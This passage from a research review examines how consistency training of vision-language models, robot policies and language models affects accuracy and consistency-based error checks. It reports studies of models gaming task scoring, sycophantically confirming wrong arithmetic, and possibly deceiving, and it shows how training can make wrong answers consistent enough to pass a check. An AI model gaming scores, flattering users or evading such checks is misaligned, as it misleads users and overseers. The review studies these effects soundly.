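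Rewording a question does not satisfy the expansion assumption, because the wordings of a question about one image are neighbors only of each other. If the model gets all of them wrong, none has a correct neighbor, and training for consistency does not push the model toward the right answer. Training that also varies the image has a better chance of correcting these errors, provided that small changes link the images the model misreads to others that it reads correctly.

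The theorem also needs a condition that rules out trivial solutions, such as calling every picture a dog, which would be perfectly consistent. When there are no pseudo-labels to start from, Wei and colleagues therefore require the classifier to use every class often enough. The classifier may still swap the names, calling all dogs cats and all cats dogs.

Experiments with language models suggest that the effect of consistency training depends on the kind of fault a model has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models a fault and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Across the five kinds that train a model on its own outputs, gaming a task's scoring became less frequent in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, became less frequent in only 25% and usually got worse. The gaming took many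 forms, while the sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, which left the training little inconsistency to remove. Sycophancy increased greatly in base Llama models but hardly at all in versions already trained to follow instructions.

Africa and Mani also prove a result about procedures that draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Such a procedure makes a fault more common if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to have it, and rarer if they are less likely to have it. This holds for any fault that an output either has or lacks, including a wrong answer. So selecting by agreement helps on questions where answers with more agreement are more likely to be right and does harm where they are more likely to be wrong, and an average over all questions can hide both effects.

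In the experiments, however, the scores hardly predicted the faults, so selection cannot explain most of the changes. Training a model on its own outputs without selecting among them reduced gaming in 70% of runs and did not increase sycophancy. An improvement after consistency training may therefore have little to do with consistency.

Another reply is that developers often train on correct answers as well. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models should be trained for consistency much more widely, and recommends adding a consistency term, weighted by λ, to an ordinary training objective based on correct answers or external rewards. It acknowledges that consistency alone has degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. When the objective includes correct answers, it penalizes a model for being consistently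 wrong about a training question.

Even limited use of correct answers can help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a language model trained on the answers it gave most often improved briefly and then got rapidly worse, but its performance stayed stable when the researchers used an answer key to mask the wrong ones. This is good evidence that labels can keep wrong answers from becoming entrenched on the questions they cover. However, an answer key for the training questions cannot show whether a model has become more accurate on new images or only more consistent.

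Pres and colleagues also argue that consistent models should be easier to oversee. A model trained to describe its own behavior accurately might report that it intends to deceive, and deception should be harder to keep up across many related questions. They may well be right about deception, but consistency does not help with honest mistakes, because a model can make the same mistake in all its answers.

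Finally, training could make the check more accurate. Suppose it removes the 60 false alarms and changes nothing else. The check would still flag 180 of the 300 wrong answers, and every flagged answer would be wrong, compared with 75% before. Of the 820 passing answers, 120 would be wrong, or 14.6%. This is plausible if a false alarm usually occurs because one wording of a question gets a different answer while the others get the right one, and if answers are more evenly divided on questions that the model gets wrong. Light training might then remove the false alarms, and only heavier training would make wrong answers consistent enough to pass.

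### Measurements that would settle it

To find out which of these things has happened, a tester needs questions with known answers that were not used in training or model selection. The tester asks the model the same questions and rephrasings before and after training, and records whether each answer is right and whether the check flags it. The tester can then compare the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of passing answers that are wrong. Overall accuracy and the flip rate cannot replace these figures.

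It also helps to track individual questions before and after training. In the example, the important ones are the 180 that the model got wrong and the check flagged. If the model now gets most of them right, training has repaired it. If most of the answers are still wrong but no longer flagged, training has entrenched the errors. The questions the model used to get right need tracking too, because overall accuracy can rise even when errors have spread to some of them.

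Comparing the trained model with a second one, trained on the same data for equally long but without the consistency term, would show whether any improvement came from training for consistency. The test may also need many questions. If the trained model contradicts itself on only 1% of questions, the check would flag about ten out of 1,000, too few to estimate how many errors it still catches.

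## Training on rephrasings with known answers

The most cautious way to train a model for consistency is to collect several wordings of each question and train the model to answer all of them correctly. This doesn't reward the model for giving the same wrong answer to every wording. The developer needs correct answers only for the training questions, so the method still suits a model that will later be asked questions nobody has answered. It should make inconsistent answers consistently correct more often than consistently wrong, though even these corrections can leave fewer inconsistencies for a consistency check to detect.

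### Making a new question from an answer

Shah and colleagues built VQA-Rephrasings to measure how much the wording of a question matters. It has 40,504 questions, each about a different photograph, and each with three rephrasings written by people who saw the original question and its correct answer. For example, "How many parking meters do you see?" became "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" Shah and colleagues used the dataset only for testing.

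Paying people to write rephrasings for training as well would have been expensive, so they had a second model generate them during training. Their method, called cycle consistency, has three steps:

1. The VQA model answers the original question Q about an image. Call its answer A′.
2. A question generator receives the image and A′ and writes a new question Q′.
3. The VQA model answers Q′ about the same image. Call this answer A″.

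Training minimizes the sum of three losses, where A is the correct answer:

total loss = L(A, A′) + λ₁ L(Q, Q′) + λ₂ L(A, A″)

The first term penalizes a wrong answer to the original question, the second penalizes the generator for straying from that question, and the third penalizes a wrong answer to the new question. Shah and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.5. Despite the method's name, the third term compares A″ with the correct answer, not with A′. If a photograph shows three birds and the model answers "two" to both questions, the first and third terms both penalize it.

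An answer such as "yes" fits many questions, so the generator also receives the parts of the image that the VQA model concentrated on. It still generates many questions that are not rephrasings. Shah and colleagues therefore keep a generated question only if the VQA model answers it correctly or if its numerical encoding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the original, where 1 is the maximum. The model learns little from questions it already answers correctly, so most of the benefit probably comes from questions kept for their similarity. They also leave out the third loss for the first 5,500 training steps, because the two partly trained models could otherwise satisfy it by producing meaningless outputs.

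The full cycle improved accuracy only with the filter. BUTD, the model that won the 2017 VQA Challenge, had an accuracy of 65.05% on standard validation questions. With the full cycle but no filter, this fell to 60.84%, and with the filter it rose to 65.53%. The other two models, Pythia and BAN, showed the same pattern. A false rephrasing paired with the original answer is a wrong label, and without the filter there were enough of these to outweigh the benefit of the correct rephrasings.

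### What the consensus score rewards

Shah and colleagues measure robustness to wording with a consensus score, CS(k). For a question with n versions, the score is the share of groups of k versions in which the model answers every version correctly. If the model gets r versions right, the score is the number of ways to choose k versions from those r, divided by the number of ways to choose k from n.

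Suppose a model answers three of four versions correctly. CS(1) is then 0.75. Three of the six possible pairs contain only right answers, so CS(2) is 0.5. Only one of the four possible triples is all correct, so CS(3) is 0.25, and CS(4) is 0. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four versions scores 0 for every k, so being consistently wrong on a single question earns no credit. But like any label-based measure, the score requires known correct answers, so it cannot be used to check answers to new questions.

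An answer counts as right if it gets any credit under standard VQA scoring, meaning at least one human annotator gave that answer to the question. Two different answers can therefore both count as right, so a perfect score does not strictly require agreement.

The table gives percentages before and after cycle-consistency training.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rephrasings | CS(4) |
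|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 61.51 → 62.44 | 51.22 → 52.58 | 34.47 → 42.55 |
| Pythia | 64.08 → 64.52 | 54.20 → 55.65 | 39.49 → 44.30 |
| BAN | 64.97 → 65.87 | 55.87 → 56.59 | 39.87 → 48.18 |

Accuracy rose by 1.5 points at most, while the average CS(4), the share of questions with all four versions right, rose by 5 to 8 points. The two can differ because CS(4) depends on how the right answers are distributed among the questions. Suppose a model gets two of four versions right on each of two questions, which gives an average CS(4) of 0. If training makes it get all four right on the first question and all four wrong on the second, accuracy is still 50%, but the average CS(4) rises to 0.5. A consistency check would have flagged both questions before training, but afterwards it flags neither if the four wrong answers match. The average CS(4) can therefore rise even as a model becomes consistently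 wrong on more questions.

The published scores should show whether this happened, since CS(1) to CS(4) together determine how many questions had each number of right answers, from zero to four. But for four of the seven models in Shah and colleagues' table, the arithmetic gives a negative number of questions with exactly two right answers. Either some of the scores are wrong or they weren't calculated as defined. The accuracy figures show a small real improvement, but the size of the consensus gain is harder to interpret.

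Shah and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. A simple confidence threshold did this slightly better after training. Its precision rose from 0.71 to 0.73 for BUTD and from 0.74 to 0.77 for Pythia, and its recall rose by one or two points. They did not test whether disagreement between a model's answers, which is a different signal from confidence in one answer, still predicted errors.

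### Extra wordings compared with an extra loss

The untrained models in that experiment never saw the generated questions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of extra wordings from that of the extra losses. To separate the two effects, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues trained one network in three ways in *Contrast and Classify* (2020). They made rephrasings by translating questions into another language and back, and kept three close matches for each question.

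| Training | CS(4) | Accuracy, standard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 51.82 | 66.46 |
| With rephrasings | 52.36 | 66.31 |
| With rephrasings and a contrastive loss | 53.99 | 66.98 |

Adding labelled rephrasings as ordinary training questions had very little effect. The contrastive loss had a larger one. It pulls the network's internal representations of a question and its rephrasings closer together and pushes apart those of questions with different correct answers. Some of the questions it pushes apart are about the same image, and others have similar wording, so the network has to use both the image and the text.

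The contrastive loss uses the answer key to decide what to pull together and what to push apart, so it does more than reward agreement. The comparison is also imperfect, since the network processed 420 examples at a time with the contrastive loss and 210 without it. The order of training mattered more than either addition. When Kant and colleagues applied the contrastive loss first and taught the answers afterwards, CS(4) fell to 49.20 and accuracy to 64.21, worse than with no rephrasings.

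Shah and colleagues had tried a loss closer to pure agreement. It trained the model to focus on the same parts of the image for both wordings, whether or not the answers were right, and it lowered Pythia's accuracy by 1.34 points. A better network helped more than any of these methods. Kant and colleagues' network, trained without rephrasings, scored 3.64 points higher on CS(4) than BAN trained with cycle consistency, at almost the same accuracy.

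### Robot policies that had learned one wording

Newer models still change their answers when questions are reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan picked 500 chest X-ray questions on which models often changed their answers, and found flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Average accuracy can hide such changes. In *OpenView* (2025), a benchmark about what lies outside the frame of a picture, GPT-5 got 59.7% of questions fully right in the original wording and 59.6% after rewording. It may have given the same answers both times, or it may have lost many right answers and gained about as many.

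Training on a fixed set of wordings can make a model depend on them. *Geo3DVQA* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on template-based questions about aerial images. When GPT-4 reworded the test questions, the trained model's accuracy fell by about 9 points, although it still scored well above the untrained model.

Robot policies show the effect in an extreme form. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot arm movements. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with groups of ten tasks. Each released version of OpenVLA was trained on one group, with a single fixed sentence for each task, and the benchmark normally tests it on the same ten sentences. In one group, the robot must pick up one of two black bowls, identified in the instruction by its position. The policy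 succeeded in 85.6% of 250 runs with the original sentences and in 47.6% with rephrasings. Swapping in synonyms lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points, while restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0.

Li and colleagues then trained the policy for 2,000 more steps on the demonstrations it had already learned from. They kept the correct actions and replaced each instruction with one of 210 rephrasings written by a language model. They also trained a control with the same demonstrations, number of steps and settings, but only the original instructions. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

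| Policy | Original instruction | Rephrasing | Withheld rephrasing | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Trained on rephrasings | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Matched control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not tested |

Training changed the effect of one rephrasing from −38.0 points to +2.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the control, the effect was still −32.0, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. When the experiment was repeated, the effect was −2.0 after training on rephrasings and −36.8 in the control. The training also helped with rephrasings in a more conversational style, which Li and colleagues had withheld from training. Typing errors, which were also absent from training, still had an effect of −6.8 points, compared with −28.8 before.

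Success with the original instructions fell slightly in both trained policies, apparently because of the extra training, though neither drop is distinguishable from zero. The same happened with OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of the policy, on a group of tasks that can be distinguished only by their instructions. Before the extra training, rephrasing those instructions lowered success by 10.4 points. Training on rephrasings eliminated this drop, while the control still had a drop of 10.0 points. However, the success rate of the policy trained on rephrasings fell from 100% to 96.8% with the original wording.

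Few studies of this kind have used matched controls, which can change the conclusion. *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025) trained two vision-language models to find the page of a document that answers a query. Training on rephrased queries made both models better at handling new wordings. As a control, the same training on the original queries helped one model much less and made the other worse.

Li and colleagues' result is repair, in the sense used earlier. The extra training cut the policy's failure rate on rephrased instructions from about half to about a sixth, because the training data paired every wording with the right action. Agreement alone would have been a poor training target. Before the extra training, Li and colleagues tried giving the policy three rephrasings at once and carrying out whichever proposed action was closest to the others. This succeeded in only 53.2% of runs. Adding the original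 instruction to the group raised success to 68.8%, still well below the 85.6% the policy achieved with the original instruction alone. They had planned to train a policy to imitate the consensus action, but dropped the plan because the consensus performed worse than their existing policy.

### Checking that the policy still reads its instruction

A policy that ignored its instructions would be perfectly consistent under rewording. To rule this out, Li and colleagues used a wrong-instruction test. They gave the policy the instruction for a different task but left the scene unchanged, and still counted a run as successful only if the robot completed the original task. Any success then shows that the policy did not need the instruction. If C is the success rate with the correct instruction and W the rate with the wrong one, the share of success that depends on the instruction is

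(C − W) / C

This share is 97% both for the original policy, (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, and after training on rephrasings, (81.6 − 2.8) / 81.6. Both figures are upper limits, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy as well as leave it without the right information. But they show that the policy did not become stable by ignoring its instructions.

Giving a robot policy the wrong object name can show when its stability under rephrasing means little. On tasks in which the robot must fetch a named object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.0% of runs with the right name and 96.4% with the wrong one. Only 2% of its success depended on the instruction, because it could infer the task from the scene. Rephrasing lowered its success rate by just 1.6 points on these tasks, which might look like a good understanding of language. A blank instruction would be a less clear test, since a policy may behave oddly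 merely because its input is unfamiliar. For a VQA model, removing the image similarly tests whether the answer depended on it.

The wrong-instruction test uses large changes of meaning, and a policy could pass it while ignoring small ones. One of the researchers judged 240 of the test rephrasings, without knowing which type each was, and decided that 78 (32%) changed the task. A language model had approved them all. In the bowl tasks, the control lost 40.2 points on the rejected rephrasings and 25.9 on the rest. The policy trained on rephrasings lost only 1.9 points on the rejected ones, so it mostly carried out the original task even when the researcher thought the rephrasing had changed it.

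The policy had learned to do this in training, where those wordings were paired with the original task's actions. Li and colleagues point out that the researcher may have been too strict, since the bowl tasks depend on fine distinctions of position, and that one person's judgments cannot settle the matter. If the researcher was right, some of the policy's new consistency is a mistake, and a check based on the same rephrasings would count it as a success.

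### Adding a reward for agreement

When a model is trained on the correct answer for every wording, also rewarding agreement between its answers may add little. Li and colleagues tested this by running the policy on the original and the rephrased instruction for the same image and penalizing the difference between the two sets of action probabilities. With this penalty, the policy succeeded in 84.4% of runs with the original instructions, 81.6% with rephrasings and 81.2% with rephrasings withheld from training. Without the penalty, training on rephrasings gave 81.6%, 83.6% and 83.6%. None of the differences is distinguishable from zero. Training on the correct actions had already brought the two sets of probabilities close together, so there was little difference left for the penalty to reduce.

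An extra loss raised CS(4) by 1.63 points for Kant and colleagues, who measured it on more than 40,000 questions. Li and colleagues' result is compatible with this. They had 250 runs per condition and a margin of error of about 5 points, so they would probably have missed an effect that small.

More recently, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, studied VLMs that watch a robot and score its progress on a task from 1 to 5. They count a contradiction when a model gives the same recording a failing score (1 or 2) under one description of the task and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on correct scores, with a penalty on the variance of its scores across rephrasings, but did not separate the effect of the correct scores from that of the penalty. On the most heavily reworded descriptions, contradictions fell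 from 20.0% of recordings to 5.7%, and the average error fell from 1.02 points to 0.37.

The model clearly became more accurate as well as more consistent, but without a version trained only on the correct scores, we can't tell how much the variance penalty contributed. A rough comparison is RoboReward-4B, an existing model of the same size, which contradicted itself on 8.6% of the same recordings, with an average error of 0.46. Its developers trained it on labelled robot recordings before Jeung and colleagues proposed the penalty, so correct labels probably account for most of the improvement.

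Jeung and colleagues also show that consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy even in models trained for neither. With light rewording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5.1% of recordings but was wrong by 1.0 point on average, while Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself on 27.1% and was wrong by 0.68. But among the 11 models they used to choose the best of 20 recordings, those that contradicted themselves less generally chose better recordings.

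Training with correct labels can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), training with both labels and an agreement loss reduced how often rephrasing changed the model's answer from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 chest X-ray questions, but the model answered three fewer questions correctly.

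### Whether disagreement still predicts failure

Someone overseeing a robot could use rephrasings of its instruction to notice when it is about to fail. Li and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA-OFT before any training on rephrasings. They added a distracting mug to the bowl scenes to make failures more common, and the policy failed in 51 of 500 runs. The robot always acted on the original instruction. Each time it planned its next movements, they also calculated what it would have done under the rephrasings and measured how much the proposed actions differed.

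Scoring whole runs would have been misleading, because a successful run ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit and so has more chances to show a large disagreement. In the scenes without the mug, the number of planning steps alone identified failures with an AUROC of 1.000. Disagreement over the whole run had an AUROC of 0.836 in those scenes, but this fell to 0.480, no better than chance, when Li and colleagues used only the first five steps of every run. They therefore compared only runs that were still in progress at the same step.

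With the mug present, disagreement predicted failure weakly, with an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.620 at each of the first seven planning steps. A threshold on the first five steps that caught 80% of the failures would also have flagged 67.5% of the successful runs. Rephrasing was still the only signal better than chance this early. Altering the camera image produced four times as much disagreement but did not predict failure in those steps. From about the twelfth step, two other signals predicted failure better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. One was how much the robot's plan changed from step to step, and the other was how much its actions changed when the researchers added noise to the network's internal activity.

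Li and colleagues did not repeat the test on any policy after training it on rephrasings. Some disagreement remained after this training. On the original OpenVLA, their measure of it fell only from 0.281 to 0.204, though the two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is rough. Nobody has measured whether the remaining disagreement still occurs mainly in runs that fail, although this is the measurement that matters most for oversight.

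Some evidence suggests the signal would be weaker. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on rephrased factual questions. The model then answered every version of a question correctly more often, mainly because it had become more consistent on questions it could already answer, and less because it had learned new facts. If robot policies improve in the same way, training removes the failures that depend on wording and leaves those that comparing rephrasings cannot detect. The trained OpenVLA policy still failed in 46 of 250 runs with the original instructions, nearly as many as in the first test. Li and colleagues have released the trained policies, so other researchers could run the missing test on them.

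## Training on entailed questions and penalising contradictions

Unlike a rephrasing, an entailed question may have a different answer from the original, and someone has to work it out. Ray and colleagues left this to two trained networks, a question generator and a consistency checker, which work on each training question as follows:

1. The generator receives the image, the question and its correct answer, and writes a question whose answer should be obvious from them. From "Who is on court?" and "man", it might write "Is the tennis court empty?"
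2. The VQA model answers the new question about the same image.
3. The checker reads both questions with their answers and classifies them as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated.
4. If the checker says "consistent" and the VQA model's confidence is above 0.7, the new question and the model's own answer become a training example. Otherwise the question is dropped.

The last step means that the model never learns directly from a contradiction. In one example, the known answer is that a curtain is brown, the generator produces the question of whether it is white, and the model answers "yes". The checker detects the contradiction, but Ray and colleagues discard the question because they consider the right answer unclear in such cases. The model is therefore trained only on answers that it already gives with some confidence.

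If the checker wrongly accepts an answer, training strengthens the error. The checker was right 90% of the time on program-written questions, the kind it was trained on, but only 64% of the time once human-written questions were mixed in. Ray and colleagues therefore accepted only its most confident verdicts, about 70% of which were correct. The checker can also miss the generator's mistakes. From the fact that a man was wearing sneakers, the generator produced the question "Where is this photo?", and the checker accepted the model's answer, "street". That answer may be right, but the sneakers are no evidence for it, so the model was trained on its own guess.

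### Results on the ConVQA questions

Ray and colleagues tested the method on ConVQA, their dataset of related questions, which has two parts. A program generated the logic part from descriptions of each picture, such as "the sofa is white". Crowd workers wrote the commonsense part, in which the questions are linked by everyday knowledge, such as that pepperoni is not vegetarian. In the table, "all right" is the percentage of question sets in which the model answered every question correctly.

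| Extra training | Logic, all right | Logic, accuracy | Commonsense, all right | Commonsense, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.25 | 70.34 | 26.13 | 60.03 |
| ConVQA | 54.68 | 83.16 | 24.70 | 59.60 |
| ConVQA, generator and checker | 54.60 | 82.79 | 25.94 | 60.78 |
| ConVQA and other questions | 36.40 | 70.94 | 25.22 | 59.56 |
| ConVQA and other questions, generator and checker | 51.41 | 81.37 | 27.49 | 60.15 |

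On the logic questions, the generator and checker added nothing to the gain from ordinary training on ConVQA's correct answers. They did help when the training data also included other kinds of questions, presumably because the generator had learned to write logic questions and so increased their share of the data. On the commonsense questions, the best result was only 1.36 points above that of the untrained model. With 1,590 test images and roughly one question set per image, that is about 22 sets, which could easily be chance.

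### Two penalties for contradictory answers

Adding a penalty to the training loss uses the contradictions that Ray and colleagues' method discards. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman tried this on photographs of the retina in *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging* (2022). Doctors grade diabetic macular edema, a swelling caused by diabetes, from 0 to 2 according to where they see deposits called hard exudates. Grade 0 means no exudates, grade 1 means exudates only away from the center of the retina, and grade 2 means some near the center. A model contradicts itself if it gives grade 0 and also reports exudates.

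Each training pair links a reasoning question, which asks for the grade, to a perception question, which asks whether there are exudates in some area. The penalty for a pair is

*H*ₚ × max(0, γ − *H*ᵣ)

where *H*ₚ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct perception answer, *H*ᵣ is the same for the reasoning question, and γ is a threshold. *H* is zero when the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. The penalty therefore applies when the model is fairly sure of the right grade, and it is largest when the model is also badly wrong about the exudates. The total loss is the ordinary loss on correct answers plus λ times the average penalty. The best results came with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

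The 2023 version by Tascon-Morales and colleagues handles any implication between two question-answer pairs. Let π₁ be the probability that the model gives to a statement, such as "It is winter", and π₂ the probability that it gives to a statement that follows from it, such as "It is not the middle of summer". The penalty is

−(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

The penalty is zero if the model gives the first statement a probability of 0 or the second a probability of 1, because the implication holds in either case. It grows without limit as the first statement's probability approaches 1 while the second's stays well below 1. Again, the total loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the average penalty. Two equivalent statements count as two implications, one in each direction.

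For the retinal questions, the implications follow from the definitions of the grades. For everyday photographs, Tascon-Morales and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions by hand and trained BERT, a small language model, to infer the logical relation between the questions in the remaining pairs. BERT was right for 78.67% of pairs, so training would have penalised some answers that did not conflict.

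Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) collected the everyday questions for *SQuINTing at VQA Models* by having people write perception questions to go with reasoning questions. One perception question for "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" is "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" Their own training method, SQuINT, teaches the model the correct answers to both questions and penalizes it for focusing on different parts of the image when answering them. The table compares the methods, using percentages from the 2023 work.

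| Questions and model | Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, BAN | None | 67.14 | 69.45 |
| | SQuINT | 67.27 | 69.87 |
| | 2022 penalty | 67.18 | 69.52 |
| | 2023 penalty | 67.36 | 70.38 |
| Everyday, LXMERT | None | 75.10 | 76.24 |
| | 2023 penalty | 75.17 | 78.75 |
| Retinal | None | 81.15 | 89.95 |
| | SQuINT | 80.58 | 89.39 |
| | 2022 penalty | 83.49 | 94.20 |
| | 2023 penalty | 83.59 | 95.78 |

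On the retinal questions, both penalties made the model more accurate as well as more consistent, which is good evidence that they corrected its mistakes. On the everyday questions, the changes in accuracy are no larger than the variation between training runs. LXMERT became 2.5 points more consistent, but training introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

Tascon-Morales and colleagues also report that training resolved 4,553 of LXMERT's 5,771 contradictions and created 1,562 new ones among the 44,111 pairs that had been consistent. By these counts, consistency rose from 88.4% to 94.4%. Both percentages are well above those in the table, so the counts probably describe a different set of pairs.

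### Removing a contradiction from either end

A model can stop contradicting itself by changing either answer. Suppose that, for the same photograph, it gives "winter" a probability of 0.8 and answers "yes" to "Is it the middle of summer?" with a probability of 0.6. An illustrative penalty, which none of these papers uses as a loss, is the product of the two probabilities, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. Lowering the probability of "yes" therefore reduces the penalty at a rate of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for "winter", so training pushes down harder on "yes", the less confident answer. If the photograph shows a snowy street, this corrects the model. If it shows a beach in July, the probabilities and the penalty are the same, but training replaces the right answer with the wrong one.

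Whether this helps on average depends on how often the more confident answer is right. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar rule without training the VQA model. The method takes the model's two most likely answers to each question, uses a second model to assess which answers are compatible, and selects the combination with the best balance of confidence and compatibility. On ConVQA's logic questions, this raised LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and ViLT's from 78.4% to 80.4%, so favouring the more confident answers was right more often than not. The method also keeps the original answers, so someone could still check them for contradictions.

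Enforcing consistency more strictly can make answers less accurate. In a text-only test of factual beliefs, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the second model's judgments with a fixed set of rules collected by people. For the smaller of two language models, consistency rose from 0.920 to 0.934, but the F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to questions where most answers are "no", fell from 0.914 to 0.862.

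Tascon-Morales and colleagues showed the same thing more directly. They found contradictions in LXMERT's yes-or-no answers and reversed one answer in each contradictory pair. Reversing the second answer raised consistency from 76.24% to 87.56% but cut accuracy from 75.10% to 65.82%. Reversing the first lowered consistency to 71.94% and accuracy to 73.81%. An answer can belong to several pairs, so changing it to fix one contradiction may create another.

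### How far the answer key protects right answers

Including the ordinary loss on correct answers limits the damage from the penalty. In the beach photograph example, "yes" is right and has a probability of 0.6. The ordinary loss, −log 0.6, pushes this probability up with a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The product penalty pushes it down with a slope of 0.8λ, so the probability of "yes" still rises unless λ is above about 2.1. Both terms push "winter" down. With this penalty, a λ of 1 or less never pushes down the right answer to a labeled question overall.

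The 2023 penalty is less safe, because both statements in each training pair are correct answers from the dataset. For the snowy street, these are "winter", with π₁ = 0.8, and "no" to the summer question, with π₂ = 0.4. Raising π₂ reduces the penalty, but so does lowering π₁, which makes the model less sure of an answer it had right. The slope with respect to π₁ is

(1 − π₂)/(1 − π₁) − log π₂ = 3 + 0.92 = 3.92

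The ordinary loss has a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the opposite direction. If the two losses give this pair equal weight, training makes the model less confident in "winter" whenever λ is above about 0.32. Tascon-Morales and colleagues set λ to 0.25 for the retinal questions and 0.01 for BAN. They found that as λ increased, consistency kept rising, while accuracy rose at first and then slowly fell. This is what we would expect if the penalty starts to turn right answers into wrong ones.

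The 2022 penalty has the same weakness in a milder form. Again with equal weights, the slope of the total loss with respect to *H*ᵣ is 1 − λ*H*ₚ. With λ = 0.5, the slope is negative when *H*ₚ is above 2, meaning the model gives the right perception answer a probability below about 14%. Training then makes the model less sure of the right grade, until its probability falls to about 37% and the penalty switches off. This cannot have happened often, since accuracy on the grades rose slightly, from 80.23% to 80.69%.

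New images have no labelled correct answers, so when a model resolves a contradiction between a right answer and a wrong one, it may change the right one.

### Scores that shared errors can raise

All the consistency scores in these experiments require an answer key, but most can still rise when a right answer becomes wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of a right answer becoming wrong |
|---|---|---|
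| Ray and colleagues | Question sets with every answer right | Cannot raise the score |
| Selvaraju and colleagues; 2022 penalty | Perception answers that are right, among pairs with a right reasoning answer | Can raise it, because the pair drops out of the count |
| 2023 penalty | Implications in which the model does not get the first statement right and the second wrong | Can raise it, because two wrong answers count as consistent |

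For example, suppose a model answers 100 reasoning questions correctly, and for 80 of them also answers the matching perception question correctly. Its score is 80%. If it then gets ten of the other 20 reasoning questions wrong, the score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, although the model has only got worse. Ray and colleagues' score is safer but, like the consensus score, it can rise without any gain in accuracy.

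In an example Tascon-Morales and colleagues give from the retinal test, the model trained without a consistency method contradicted itself about an image. Two other models, one trained with SQuINT and the other with the 2022 penalty, gave the same image grade 2 and reported exudates. These answers were consistent but both wrong. A consistency check would have flagged the first model's answers and passed those of the other two.

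In *Logically Consistent Loss for Visual Question Answering*, Le Ngo, Tran and colleagues (2020) grouped training questions about the same object and added a loss based on the logical relations between them. Accuracy on entailed questions rose from 74.54% to 79.21%, while overall accuracy rose only from 55.80% to 56.01%. Grouping alone accounted for about 3 points of the gain on entailed questions. One picture shows a cat on a towel. When asked in three different wordings what was under the cat, the original model said "paper" once and "blanket" twice, while the trained model said "paper" every time. The trained model also correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a towel was under the cat. Comparing the three open answers would no longer expose the error, but comparing them with the yes-or-no answer might.

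Selvaraju and colleagues published enough detail to show what happened to pairs of errors. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Both right | Only reasoning right | Only perception right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.05 | 19.73 | 17.40 | 12.83 |
| Perception questions added | 53.21 | 16.62 | 19.40 | 10.77 |
| SQuINT | 53.90 | 16.24 | 19.34 | 10.52 |

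Pairs of wrong answers became rarer, so the higher score did not come from shared errors. We can estimate the effect on the check by supposing that it flags all pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only those. It would have flagged 57.6% of the wrong reasoning answers before SQuINT and 64.8% after, while the share of correct reasoning answers it flagged would have fallen from 28.3% to 23.2%. Training left the reasoning answers almost unchanged but raised accuracy on the perception questions from 67.5% to 73.2%, which improved the check by making the perception answers a better standard for judging the reasoning answers.

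This estimate is optimistic in two ways. A real check would miss many of these pairs, because a single perception answer often does not settle the reasoning question. The model may also have learned which answers are common among perception questions rather than how to see better. Selvaraju and colleagues tested for this with a balanced set of perception questions. Their consistency score rose only from 75.67% to 75.76% on that set, compared with a rise from 71.73% to 76.84% on the full set.

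### Logical consistency in newer models

The models in these experiments are small and old. Jing and colleagues trained newer ones, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on pairs of logically equivalent questions about 5,000 photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and supplied answers that were often wrong. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favors those that earn more reward than the others.

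An answer earns 1 point for matching GPT-4.1's answer and another 0.5 if the model's answers to the two questions are both right or both wrong by that standard. The possible rewards are therefore:

- 1.5 for a right answer paired with a right one
- 1 for a right answer paired with a wrong one
- 0.5 for a wrong answer paired with a wrong one
- 0 for a wrong answer paired with a right one

A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, whatever the other answer is. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses a stricter reward, which a model receives in full only if it answers correctly both before and after the options are shuffled.

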